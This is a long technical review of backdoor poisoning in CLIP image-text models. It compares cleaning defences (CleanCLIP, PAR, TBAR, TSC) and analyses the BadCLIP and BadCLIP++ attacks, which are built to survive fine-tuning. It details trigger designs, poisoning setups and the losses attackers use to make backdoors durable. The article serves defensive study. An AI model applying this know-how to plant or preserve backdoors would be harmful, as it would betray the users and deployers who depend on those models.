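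## Why do some simple triggers outlast CleanCLIP, and what removes them?

CleanCLIP removes triggers made of random noise much better than triggers with a regular pattern. In one set of tests on OpenAI's ResNet-50, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 14.5% for a noise patch but only to 62.3% for a striped patch of the same size. Perturb and Recover (PAR), which pushes the model's embeddings away from their poisoned positions, removes more of these backdoors for about the same loss of accuracy. After PAR, the striped patch still works on about 40% of images. Two other methods edit the weights more directly, but the papers that introduced them don't include tests on these patterns in CLIP.

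### Stripes, triangles and text

Singh and colleagues first posted their experiments in December 2024 and published them in 2026. They kept the two standard kinds of trigger, the patch and the overlay, and changed only the pattern:

- The striped patch is a 16-by-16-pixel square of brightly coloured stripes, each one pixel wide.
- The striped overlay spreads such stripes over the whole image at a strength of 0.03, so no pixel changes by more than about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
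- The triangle overlay consists of faint triangles with 14-pixel sides, at a strength of 0.15.
- The text trigger is the red "Watermarked" overlay from their embedding plots.

The attacker can make any of these without access to the model. The text also looks like an ordinary watermark, so someone checking the dataset by eye might well leave it in.

Singh and colleagues planted each trigger in OpenAI's models with 2,000 poisoned pairs, as before, then cleaned the models with 250,000 other CC3M pairs. For CleanCLIP, they made five passes over the clean pairs at a learning rate of 0.00002. The table gives zero-shot ASR on ImageNet.

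| Trigger | ResNet-50, poisoned | ResNet-50, after CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, poisoned | ViT-B/32, after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% | 19.5% | 50.9% | 0.1% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 61.8% | 99.8% | 15.2% |
| Triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 99.7% | 91.4% |
| Text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 99.8% | 62.9% |

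Cleaning lowered clean accuracy from about 57% to 53% on the ResNet-50 and from about 59% to 55% on the ViT-B/32.

On both encoders, every patterned trigger kept a higher ASR than the noise trigger of the same kind. The encoder and target label also mattered. The striped overlay was much harder to remove from the ResNet-50 than from the ViT-B/32, while the reverse was true of the triangles. With the striped patch on a ResNet-50, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 62.3% for "banana", 37.7% for "refrigerator" and 72.9% for "strawberry".

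### Why does the noise go and the pattern stay?

CleanCLIP trains the image encoder to match each photograph with a distorted copy of itself. Singh and colleagues think this works on noise triggers because the distortions include random noise. However, the distortions come from AutoAugment, whose published list of operations has shears, rotations and colour changes but no added noise, so they probably resemble noise triggers only loosely. For example, sharpening an image or reducing its number of colours can make it grainy. Neither operation produces bright stripes or letters, so a part of the encoder that responds only to stripes would stay inactive during cleaning and survive it.

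An experiment by Singh and colleagues supports this account. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions reduced the striped overlay's ASR from 61.8% to 0.1%, without lowering clean accuracy relative to ordinary CleanCLIP. The text trigger's ASR fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. Teaching the encoder to ignore one pattern therefore gives little protection against another, and a defender cannot list every pattern an attacker might choose.

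Giving the added losses more weight did not help either. Singh and colleagues raised the weight as high as 1,000, and the striped patch's ASR stayed roughly constant even when clean accuracy fell. In the original CleanCLIP experiments, a higher weight had steadily weakened the noise-overlay backdoor.

A higher learning rate did weaken the striped patch, but at a price:

| CleanCLIP's learning rate | ASR, striped patch | Clean accuracy |
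|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| 0.00002 | 62.3% | 53.0% |
| 0.00003 | 16.8% | 49.8% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP can remove this backdoor only by damaging the model in general, and that its added losses contribute nothing. That is plausible for stripes, but they did not run a control that fine-tunes with CLIP's loss alone at the highest learning rate, which would show whether the added losses helped.

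RoCLIP uses the same distortions, but its results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Singh and colleagues adapted it from pretraining to fine-tuning by starting from the poisoned ResNet-50 and training for 24 passes on the poisoned dataset. It left 7.0% for the striped overlay, where CleanCLIP had left 61.8%, but it left 75.1% for the noise patch, which CleanCLIP handles fairly well. It also left 82.0% for the striped patch, 37.1% for triangles and 59.1% for text, and clean accuracy fell to between 47% and 48%. The comparison is not like-for-like, because RoCLIP's training data still contained the poisoned pairs, but the distortions alone clearly don't determine which triggers survive.

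CleanCLIP works against some triggers with regular patterns. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that it cut the ASR of SIG, the sine-wave trigger, from 99.01% to 5.51% on a ViT-B/32. SIG's stripes are much broader than the one-pixel stripes above, so they may affect different parts of the encoder.

### How PAR works

PAR starts from two copies of the poisoned model. One copy stays frozen as a record of where the poisoned model put each image and caption. The other copy is trained on clean pairs, and for each batch PAR measures how far its embeddings have moved from the frozen copy's:

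$$
S_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^{\text{old}}\rVert^2,\qquad
S_{\text{text}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert T_j-T_j^{\text{old}}\rVert^2
$$

PAR then subtracts these distances from CLIP's usual loss, so that moving away lowers the total:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{image}}\le\theta]\,S_{\text{image}}+\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{text}}\le\theta]\,S_{\text{text}}\Big)
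$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Once a distance exceeds the threshold $\theta$, its term becomes zero and stops pushing the embeddings apart. CLIP's loss then repairs the match between images and captions. If this brings the embeddings back within the threshold, the push starts again.

Singh and colleagues set the threshold to 2.15. This distance is again 2 minus twice the cosine, so

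$$
2.15=2-2\cos\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\cos\alpha=-0.075,\qquad \alpha\approx 94^\circ
$$

The average clean image therefore ends up at slightly more than a right angle to its old position.

Accuracy can survive such a large move because CLIP only compares images with captions. If the same rotation $R$ acts on every embedding, all the similarities stay the same:

$$
\langle RI_j,RT_k\rangle=\langle I_j,T_k\rangle
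$$

This identity also holds for a triggered dog and the banana sentence, so the loss allows a model to satisfy the threshold by rotating all its embeddings, which would leave the backdoor intact. PAR relies on training to change the embeddings less uniformly, which disrupts the link between trigger and target, and on the clean pairs to repair only the links they use.

The training mostly goes as Singh and colleagues intended. In a ResNet-50 with the text trigger, CLIP's loss rose sharply as the embeddings moved, then fell once they reached the threshold. The ASR dropped during both phases.

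A test on SigLIP, a related image-text model, suggests that moving embeddings far does not by itself guarantee that a backdoor is removed. Singh and colleagues set the distance threshold to 3.4, which corresponds to a cosine of −0.7, so the embeddings nearly reversed direction. After PAR, the ASR was still 36.6% for the striped patch and 30.9% for the text trigger.

### What PAR removes, and at what cost

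The table compares zero-shot ASR after CleanCLIP and after PAR. Clean accuracy after PAR was about 53% on the ResNet-50 and 55% on the ViT-B/32, close to CleanCLIP's.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Noise overlay | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
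| Striped overlay | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Triangles | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Text | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |

PAR does better in every row, but it does not fully remove the striped-patch backdoor. The 42.4% is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. With "refrigerator" as the target, PAR left 34.4% and CleanCLIP left 37.7%, which is not a clear difference.

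The cleaning itself reduces accuracy. PAR lowered an unpoisoned ResNet-50's accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3%, so a user who applies it as a precaution loses accuracy even if the model was never poisoned.

PAR's better results depend on its learning-rate schedule and image distortions as well as its new loss. When PAR used CleanCLIP's schedule instead of its own, the attack success rate for the striped overlay was 25.4% rather than 0.1%. Singh and colleagues say the schedule has little effect, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. PAR distorts its training images more gently than CleanCLIP does, adding random noise to some and blanking out a small square in others that covers 0.5% to 1% of the image. Without the noise, the attack success rate for the striped overlay was 18.7%. These distortions resemble two kinds of trigger, a noise overlay and a small patch, which may partly explain PAR's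 results on those triggers.

There is also evidence that the loss itself matters. PAR removed more of the backdoors than CleanCLIP, even though the crude limit on weight change used earlier (updates times peak learning rate) is lower for PAR, at about 0.04 versus 0.10.

### A backdoor that zero-shot tests miss

For the triangles on the ViT-B/32, the zero-shot figure of 15.9% understates how much of the backdoor survives PAR. In Singh and colleagues' caption-search test, a banana caption still appeared in the top five for 91.5% of triggered photographs after PAR, and raising the threshold to 2.3 lowered this only to 89.2%. At the original threshold, the correct caption came first for 2.1% of triggered photographs, compared with 43.4% of clean ones.

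The fact that a top-five place is easier to achieve than first place can't be the whole explanation, because the striped patch on the same encoder gave similar results in caption search (51.6%) and zero-shot classification (50.1%). The triangles may leave an image close to the banana captions but slightly closer to another of ImageNet's thousand classes. A company that tested only on ImageNet would think it had removed most of the backdoor.

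### Cleaning with synthetic images

Because clean web pairs are hard to obtain, Singh and colleagues also tried SynthCLIP, a dataset of captions paired with AI-generated images. These results are for the ViT-B/32.

| Clean data | Striped patch, ASR | Clean accuracy | Text, ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 CC3M pairs | 50.1% | 54.4% | 37.3% | 56.1% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9% | 50.0% | 5.9% | 49.5% |
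| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7% | 48.0% | 5.2% | 49.3% |

The striped-patch model had a clean ImageNet accuracy of 59.8% before cleaning, and it lost about a fifth of that accuracy when cleaned to the lowest ASR. Caption search on clean COCO photographs declined much less. The score was 69.4% after training on 500,000 synthetic pairs, almost the same as after training on real pairs.

Singh and colleagues attribute the ImageNet loss to the difference between generated and real pictures. The same difference may explain the lower ASR, since unfamiliar data probably change the encoder more. But real pairs with a higher threshold gave a worse trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy. At a threshold of 2.3, the striped patch still had an ASR of 40.6%, and clean accuracy was 52.3%.

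The amount of real data also matters. On the ResNet-50, the striped patch's attack success rate (ASR) after PAR was 76.8% with 50,000 pairs and 56.0% with 100,000. The striped overlay was much easier to remove, with ASRs of 13.4% and 0.5%. Even when 50 of the 250,000 supposedly clean pairs carried the striped overlay, PAR reduced its ASR to 10.7%.

On a larger encoder, ViT-L/14 with 336-by-336-pixel images, PAR cut the striped patch's ASR from 100% to 0.0%, while CleanCLIP left it at 84.5%. But PAR also lowered clean accuracy from 73.5% to 65.8%, a drop three points larger than CleanCLIP's.

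All these structured backdoors were planted in models that had already been trained. Singh and colleagues' only test on a model trained from scratch on poisoned data used the ordinary Blended trigger, whose success rate PAR reduced from 91.3% to 0.0%. That model classified 5.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, so the test is weak evidence of how PAR would work on a strong model that learned a stripe or text trigger during pretraining.

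### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

To find the weight change that they subtract, Abdelraheem and colleagues first make the backdoor stronger. In their method, TBAR, the defender trains the poisoned model briefly on triggered images with target captions and records how the weights change. Subtracting a multiple of that change from the poisoned weights should then weaken the backdoor:

$$
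\hat v=w_{\text{after}}-w_{\text{poisoned}},\qquad w_{\text{cleaned}}=w_{\text{poisoned}}-\beta\,\hat v
$$

The defender chooses $\beta$ by trying several values on a validation set. The method relies on the direction $\hat v$ strongly affecting triggered images and barely affecting clean ones.

In the main tests on models poisoned with image-caption pairs, the defender knows the trigger and has 1,500 triggered pairs. The table gives ASR on the ViT-B/32, with clean accuracy in brackets.

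| Treatment | Noise patch | Noise overlay | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.48% (61.69%) | 99.67% (61.39%) | 93.12% (61.32%) |
| CLIP's loss, 100,000 clean pairs | 13.72% (51.41%) | 2.01% (51.77%) | 0.05% (51.58%) |
| CleanCLIP, 100,000 clean pairs | 4.11% (51.41%) | 0.05% (51.02%) | 0.04% (51.09%) |
| TBAR, trigger known | 0.38% (59.28%) | 0.09% (60.46%) | 0.05% (60.14%) |
| TBAR, trigger reconstructed | 0.33% (60.29%) | 0.90% (55.56%) | 0.64% (56.85%) |

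Plain fine-tuning already removed most of these backdoors, so TBAR's main advantage here is accuracy. The accuracy difference is larger on tasks outside the cleaning data. The model backdoored with the noise patch scored 63.84% on CIFAR-100 before cleaning, 48.38% after CleanCLIP and 63.89% after TBAR.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to reconstruct one. Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, a detection tool that searches for the smallest pattern that makes the embeddings of different images alike. They added this pattern to clean images, took the model's most common prediction as the target label, and wrote captions to match that label. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, they kept increasing $\beta$ for about ten steps after the reconstructed trigger stopped working, as long as clean accuracy stayed above a set limit.

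Using a reconstructed trigger worked well for the ViT-B/32 but less well for the noise patch on a ViT-L/14, where TBAR left an attack success rate of 15.28% with the reconstructed trigger and 0.14% with the real one. For SIG, the reconstructed pattern made both the poisoned model and a clean CLIP model answer "television". Abdelraheem and colleagues identified the actual target, "banana", only by comparing the poisoned model's class scores with the clean model's. A defender who has the clean original could use it instead of repairing the poisoned model.

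The method may also fail earlier, when DECREE reconstructs the trigger. In tests by Liang and colleagues, DECREE's detection rate was 100% for Blended and 80% for BadNet, but 50% for WaNet and 40% for SIG. Abdelraheem and colleagues did not test one-pixel stripes, triangles or text, so it is unclear whether DECREE could reconstruct those triggers well enough.

### Scrambling the network and repairing it

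*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), which mixes a poisoned model with a reordered copy of itself. The method relies on the fact that swapping two units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes.

For example, the first unit in a layer might detect fur and the second the trigger, while the copy has them in the opposite order. Averaging the two sets of weights then gives two units that are each half fur detector and half trigger detector, and neither works properly. Training on clean photographs can restore the fur detector, because the loss depends on it, but doesn't push the model to restore the trigger detector.

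TSC does this in four steps:

1. It reorders the units of the copy so that each layer's outputs differ as much as possible from the original's.
2. It trains a curved path of weights between the two models on clean data and picks a model partway along.
3. It reorders that model to line up with the poisoned one again, trains a second path between them, and picks another model. This step recovers accuracy.
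4. It repeats the process, starting from the model it has just picked.

Each path is a Bézier curve,

$$
\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2w_A+2t(1-t)w_M+t^2w_B
$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the fixed ends and training changes only $w_M$. For CLIP, Peng and colleagues used two rounds and picked the model at $t=0.25$. Its weights are 56% $w_A$, 38% $w_M$ and 6% $w_B$.

Peng and colleagues prove that reordering raises an upper bound on the loss along the path. A higher upper bound doesn't mean the loss on triggered images is higher, and the same result applies to clean images, so the evidence for TSC comes from its experiments.

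Those experiments are encouraging for one attack, BadEncoder. Peng and colleagues planted it in OpenAI's ResNet-50 with the target "truck", then cleaned the model with the whole COCO dataset of about 120,000 captioned images. On STL-10, a ten-class photo dataset, zero-shot ASR fell from 99.86% to 0.88% and clean accuracy from 94.06% to 90.25%. On Food-101, a food photo dataset to which they added "truck" as a class, ASR fell from 99.96% to 0.28% and accuracy from 67.72% to 61.69%. ASR was similarly low with linear probes.

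The reordering seems to be essential. An older method, mode connectivity repair, trains the same kind of path between the poisoned model and a fine-tuned version of it, but doesn't reorder the units. It left zero-shot ASR above 99% on both datasets.

Liang and colleagues report the opposite result for TSC in 2026. In their ResNet-50 tests, the attack success rate after TSC was still 93.89% for BadNet, 96.52% for Blended and 94.08% for WaNet. It was 84.27% for the attack they call BadEncoder, although their version is closer to an ordinary noise patch.

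Differences between the attacks may explain part of this, but the implementation is a more likely cause. In the same study, plain fine-tuning with the same learning rate and number of passes reduced BadNet's attack success to 64.52%, so Liang and colleagues' version of TSC removed less of the backdoor than ordinary training did. They describe TSC as full retraining followed by a stage that keeps predictions consistent across different views of an image. They don't mention reordered units or paths, and they trained for ten passes, while Peng and colleagues used 200 for each path. The 93.89% is therefore weak evidence against the original method. However, Peng and colleagues did not test TSC on a CLIP backdoor planted with false captions.

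The original version also requires much more training than PAR. Two rounds with two paths each make 800 passes over COCO, or about 96 million image presentations, compared with 2.5 million for PAR.

### What does the defender have to know?

All these methods require access to the model's weights, but they differ in what else the defender needs.

| Method | Data | Knowledge of the attack |
|---|---|---|
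| CleanCLIP | 100,000 to 250,000 clean pairs | None, but the distortions may need to resemble the trigger |
| RoCLIP, as fine-tuning | The poisoned dataset | None |
| PAR | 250,000 clean pairs, real or synthetic | None |
| TBAR, trigger known | 1,500 triggered pairs | Trigger and target label |
| TBAR, trigger reconstructed | Clean images | None in advance, but DECREE must recover a usable trigger |
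| TSC | About 120,000 clean images with captions | None, but the defender must know the original training procedure |

A defender who knows the trigger can also tell when to stop. Without it, they can measure clean accuracy but not ASR. Singh and colleagues tuned PAR on a ResNet-50 with the striped patch, where they could measure both, and reused the settings for other triggers and encoders. A defender can copy those settings for CLIP but has less guidance for another kind of model. For SigLIP, Singh and colleagues chose the threshold of 3.4 without a search and said it was probably not the best value.

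A defender could plant their own backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether the cleaning removes it. A striped patch would be a stricter test than a noise patch, since a method that removes a noise-patch backdoor can fail on a striped one. The defender should run the test on caption search as well as on ImageNet.

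## Can a trigger be designed to survive fine-tuning?

A trigger can be designed to survive fine-tuning, at least the fairly gentle kind that designers of such triggers have tried. On OpenAI's ResNet-50, the 2024 BadCLIP attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.60% after fine-tuning with CleanCLIP, and its 2026 successor, BadCLIP++, had 99.98%. But BadCLIP++ reached that rate only when the attacker controlled the training. When the attacker could only tamper with the data, its ASR after CleanCLIP was 81.13%, lower than BadCLIP's. The mathematical argument that the backdoor survives covers only small steps near the poisoned weights, and another team has used stronger cleaning to reduce BadCLIP's ASR much further than CleanCLIP did.

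### How BadCLIP works

A clean CLIP model does not associate a patch of random noise with bananas, so poisoning has to create the whole association. BadCLIP creates part of it beforehand by adjusting the patch on a clean copy of the model until the model places images with the patch close to both banana captions and banana photographs. The attacker then poisons the model using CLIP's ordinary loss.

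Liang and colleagues expected that planting this backdoor would change the weights less, leaving less for a detection tool to find. They also expected fine-tuning to weaken the backdoor less, because the clean pairs include some photos of real bananas. If triggered images resemble those photos, training that keeps the photos matched to their captions should help keep the triggered images matched to banana captions too.

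Their tests support the idea that resemblance helps a backdoor survive. TrojVQA, in the first row, is an older attack in which the attacker optimises a patch for a single sentence about a banana.

| What the patch resembles | ASR before cleaning | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One banana sentence (TrojVQA) | 98.21% | 44.30% |
| Banana photographs | 97.17% | 65.24% |
| Varied banana captions | 98.52% | 74.47% |
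| Both photographs and captions | 98.62% | 87.56% |
| Both, with a deliberate choice of images to poison | 98.81% | 89.60% |

All five worked almost equally well before cleaning, so the design mainly affects how much of the backdoor survives cleaning. The last step adds only two points, which could be due to chance.

The evidence for a small change in the weights is less direct. The supplementary material of *BadCLIP* reports the size of the trigger pattern that the detection tool DECREE reconstructed for each encoder, which is usually small if the encoder is backdoored. The size was 25,205 for the clean encoder, 2,599 for the encoder backdoored with TrojVQA and 29,146 for the one backdoored with a patch optimised on banana captions. DECREE clearly missed the backdoor in the last of these, but nobody measured how far the weights had moved.

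Poisoning only photographs that the model already represented as slightly banana-like made the backdoor less durable. The ASR fell from 95.97% before CleanCLIP to 24.54% after it, compared with a fall from 99.46% to 72.53% for randomly chosen photographs. This doesn't fit the simple version of the theory, in which an easily planted backdoor is always durable and the banana-like photographs should therefore be the best to poison. The model could probably match them to their false captions partly without the patch, so it learned a weaker link to the patch itself.

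Liang and colleagues describe the ideal trigger as one that fools the original model without any poisoning. Some of the 89.60% may therefore come from the patch alone, as with the linear probes. A tester could check this by running the same patch on OpenAI's unpoisoned model, before and after CleanCLIP.

### What BadCLIP++ adds

In BadCLIP++, the patch looks like a small QR code, and each poisoned caption is the original with a phrase about bananas inserted. Liang and colleagues wanted to make the poisoned pairs harder for filters to detect. The disguise weakens the attack. Changing only BadCLIP's captions this way lowered its ASR from 98.81% to 63.22% before cleaning, and CleanCLIP then reduced it to 23.95%.

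The attacker makes up for this loss by refining the poisoned data. They optimise the patch so that triggered images form a tight cluster centred near the average banana photograph. They also choose pairs whose mixed captions are, on average, close to real banana captions.

Liang and colleagues call this data-only version "black-box", but the attacker still needs a clean model's weights to design the patch. Singh and colleagues class the original BadCLIP as "gray-box" for that reason. An attacker targeting a public OpenAI model can easily get the weights. Someone planting pairs on the web to poison a future model would have to design the patch on an existing model and hope it also works on the new one.

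An attacker who also runs the training can add two losses. The first pulls triggered images and their captions closer together. It is meant to leave the weights in a flat region, where small changes barely affect the backdoor. The second, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that matter for the model's ordinary abilities.

The table lists these versions separately. All of them use the 2026 study's usual poisoning and cleaning settings on OpenAI's ResNet-50. "Plain" means fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss. Clean accuracy afterwards was between 52% and 55%.

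| Attack | Special training losses | Before | Plain | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | None | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% | 1.61% |
| BadCLIP++, data only | None | 98.92% | 93.41% | 81.13% | Not reported |
| BadCLIP++, partial | Flat-region loss | 99.99% | 97.34% | 99.98% | Not reported |
| BadCLIP++, full | Both | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.32% |

The refined data disguise the attack better than BadCLIP does, but do not make it clearly more durable. Nearly all the extra resistance to CleanCLIP appears when the attacker adds the flat-region loss. The figures near 100% therefore apply to downloading a model from a malicious publisher. They are weak evidence of what someone could achieve by only posting false captions, and even the data-only version was tested by poisoning a finished model, not by pretraining one from scratch.

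CleanerCLIP, which Xun, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends CleanCLIP with artificial combinations of clean examples. It almost eliminated BadCLIP but left the ordinary BadNet patch with an attack success rate of 38.77%, compared with 17.13% under CleanCLIP. So a defence can work better against an elaborate trigger than against a crude one. Without a CleanerCLIP result for the data-only version, it is unclear whether the 96.32% depends on the attacker controlling the training.

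The BadCLIP++ abstract claims an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defences, but the paper's own tables show an ASR of 96.32% after CleanerCLIP, 97.05% after RoCLIP and 0.37% after SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP also reduced clean accuracy to 15.21%. Eleven of the nineteen defences only flag suspicious models, images or training pairs, so they don't produce a cleaned model whose ASR could be measured.

### Cleaning with other data

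Changing the source of the clean pairs did not remove BadCLIP either. After CleanCLIP fine-tuning, the attack success rate was still 87.21% with 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions and 79.96% with 85,000 from COCO. Both sources weakened the backdoor slightly more than the original pairs did, but they also reduced clean accuracy further, to about 49%.

A retrieval test again shows that a zero-shot figure can understate how much of a backdoor remains. After cleaning on COCO, BadCLIP still ranked the target first for 58.90% of triggered queries and in the top ten for 95.94%. For BadCLIP++, the figures were 96.62% and 99.82%.

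Liang and colleagues also tested the cluster of triggered images directly, without class labels. They set a similarity threshold that at most one clean image in 10,000 would pass, then measured the share of triggered images that passed. With 1,000 poisoned pairs and all the training losses, the share was 90.31% before CleanCLIP and 82.31% after. With 1,500 pairs, it was 98.54% before and 97.12% after, so the amount of poisoned data still matters even for a trigger designed to survive fine-tuning.

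### Does the theory guarantee survival?

The first version of the theory covers one step of gradient descent on clean data. A step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by roughly $-\eta\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle$, where $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{ft}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. The backdoor loss rises only if these gradients oppose each other. The 2024 supplement assumes that they don't, because the poisoned pairs resemble real banana pairs. It also ignores curvature, which matters more as the steps get larger.

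The 2026 version is the inequality that helped to explain supervised fine-tuning. It adds the curvature term $\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2$, and it rules out any forgetting only if

$$
\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle>0
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\eta\le\frac{2\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle}{\kappa\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2}
$$

The theorem shows only that the inner product is zero or more. If it is zero, the largest safe step is also zero, so the theorem as stated guarantees nothing about an actual training step.

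Its proof gets a little further. Let $u$ be the vector from the average non-banana image to the average banana image, and $\Delta$ the vector from the average banana to the centre of the triggered cluster. The proof uses $u$ in place of the clean gradient and $u+\Delta$ in place of the backdoor gradient. Then

$$
\langle u,u+\Delta\rangle\ge\lVert u\rVert\,\big(\lVert u\rVert-\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)
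$$

This is positive if the triggered cluster is closer to the bananas than the bananas are to other images. To extend the result from embeddings to weights, the proof needs the stricter condition $\lVert u\rVert>\kappa_G\lVert\Delta\rVert$, where $\kappa_G$ measures how unevenly changes in the weights affect the embeddings. If $\kappa_G$ were 100, the cluster would have to be a hundred times closer to the bananas than the bananas are to other images. Liang and colleagues don't report its value.

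The substitution is also doubtful because CLIP's real gradient depends on the pairs in the batch, and most CC3M batches contain no bananas. The gradient from a batch of dogs and boats has no particular tendency to move embeddings towards those of bananas.

Liang and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the real gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction:

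| Model | Average cosine | Batches with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 0.0349 | 75.0% |
| BadCLIP++ after CleanCLIP | 0.0449 | 92.2% |
| BadCLIP | −0.0014 | 42.2% |
| BadCLIP after CleanCLIP | −0.0080 | 39.1% |

An average cosine of 0.0349 means an angle of about 88 degrees, so even in BadCLIP++ the gradients are almost perpendicular. In a quarter of the batches they did not point the same way at all, even though the measurements covered only iterations that met the theory's closeness condition. BadCLIP showed no alignment and still kept about nine-tenths of its success after cleaning, so a backdoor can survive without alignment, at least at this learning rate. Small steps in a nearly unrelated direction may be enough to explain its survival.

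The same measurements allow a rough test of the step-size condition, which one can rewrite as

$$
\frac{\lVert g_{\text{bd}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert}\ge\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{2\cos\theta}
$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. Liang and colleagues estimated the largest curvature of the backdoor loss in BadCLIP++ at 160,000. With the average cosine and their own cleaning rate of 0.0000045, the backdoor gradient would have to be about ten times as large as the clean one. At the rate of 0.0001 from the 2023 supervised experiment, it would have to be about 230 times as large. They don't report the sizes, but a backdoor that already works on 99.99% of images probably has little left to learn, so a ratio of ten would be surprising.

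This calculation is crude because it uses averages and assumes plain gradient descent, while the cleaning runs used AdamW. Still, the guarantee probably did not hold even in the experiments where the backdoor survived. A backdoor can survive without the guarantee because the inequality only sets an upper limit on the damage, and the actual damage can be smaller.

Flatness helps only to a limited extent. The largest curvature was 327,000 for BadCLIP, about twice that of BadCLIP++, so BadCLIP++ can tolerate steps about twice as large. But the supervised learning rate is 22 times the one Liang and colleagues used for cleaning. The argument also covers only one step at a time, near the poisoned weights. A cleaning run takes about 15,600 steps, and the conditions would have to hold again at each one.

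The abstract wrongly describes the result as a "non-increasing upper bound" on ASR, which would not stop ASR from falling. The inequality concerns the average backdoor loss, and individual images can still change class even if that average stays low.

### Why do two teams disagree about BadCLIP?

Singh and colleagues reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 40.1% with CleanCLIP, where Liang and colleagues had reached only 89.60%. PAR, the method that pushes embeddings away from their poisoned positions, reduced it to 30.4%. The two teams' usual settings differed in several ways:

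| | Liang and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 1,500 among 500,000 | 2,000 plus 400,000 clean |
| Clean pairs for CleanCLIP | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Passes over the clean pairs | 10 | 5 |
| Learning rate for CleanCLIP | 0.0000045 | 0.00002 |
| ASR after CleanCLIP | 89.60% | 40.1% |

The learning rate is the most likely explanation. The crude limit on weight change used earlier is similar for the two teams, about 0.07 for the first and 0.10 for the second. But the curvature term in the inequality grows with the square of the learning rate, and the sum of the squared rates over the whole run is about six times as large for Singh and colleagues. Their striped patch was also sensitive to CleanCLIP's learning rate.

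The amount of clean data may also have contributed, but the sources disagree on it. The main 2024 paper gives 100,000 clean pairs, while its supplement gives 10,000, which would have made the first team's cleaning far weaker still. The lower figure is probably an error, because the 2026 appendix gives 100,000 for what appear to be the same runs.

The two papers appear to report the same runs, because their cleaning results for BadCLIP, BadNet, Blended and TrojVQA match to the second decimal place. The 92.50% and 89.60% therefore count as one measurement, not two. The SIG results seem to have been shifted one column when they were copied. The 2024 paper gives SIG 80.38% before cleaning and 30.89% after plain fine-tuning, but the 2026 table lists these numbers under plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP. The 80.38% quoted earlier as evidence that SIG resists plain fine-tuning is therefore probably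 an error.

The patches could also differ in strength, since an attacker has to optimise a new one for each model and target. The teams could settle this by exchanging poisoned models and cleaning each at both learning rates. For a defender, the higher rate is the better starting point, but a model with an ASR of 40.1% or even 30.4% is still far from safe.

### Defences that do more than retrain on clean pairs

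Repulsive visual prompt tuning doesn't change CLIP's original weights. It trains a small set of extra inputs to the image encoder, equal to 0.27% of the model's parameters, to push the resulting features away from the original ones. In its developers' tests against advanced multimodal attacks, it lowered ASR from 89.70% to 2.76%. Since the original weights don't move, placing them in a flat region doesn't directly protect the backdoor. But the backdoor presumably remains in those weights, so removing the extra inputs would restore the poisoned encoder.

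*InverTune* (2026) reconstructs the trigger before repairing the model. This gives the defender images that can activate the backdoor, and these provide a direct signal for removing it that clean pairs do not. The theory behind BadCLIP++ assumes fine-tuning on clean data alone, so it does not cover this case.

All the BadCLIP++ figures come from the team that designed the attack. The team tested it against nineteen defences, but these did not include either of these methods or PAR. The four fine-tuning defences all ran at the same low learning rate. Reconstructing the trigger could be difficult, since DECREE, which searches for a trigger, flagged BadCLIP++ in only 10% of tests and BadCLIP in 30%.
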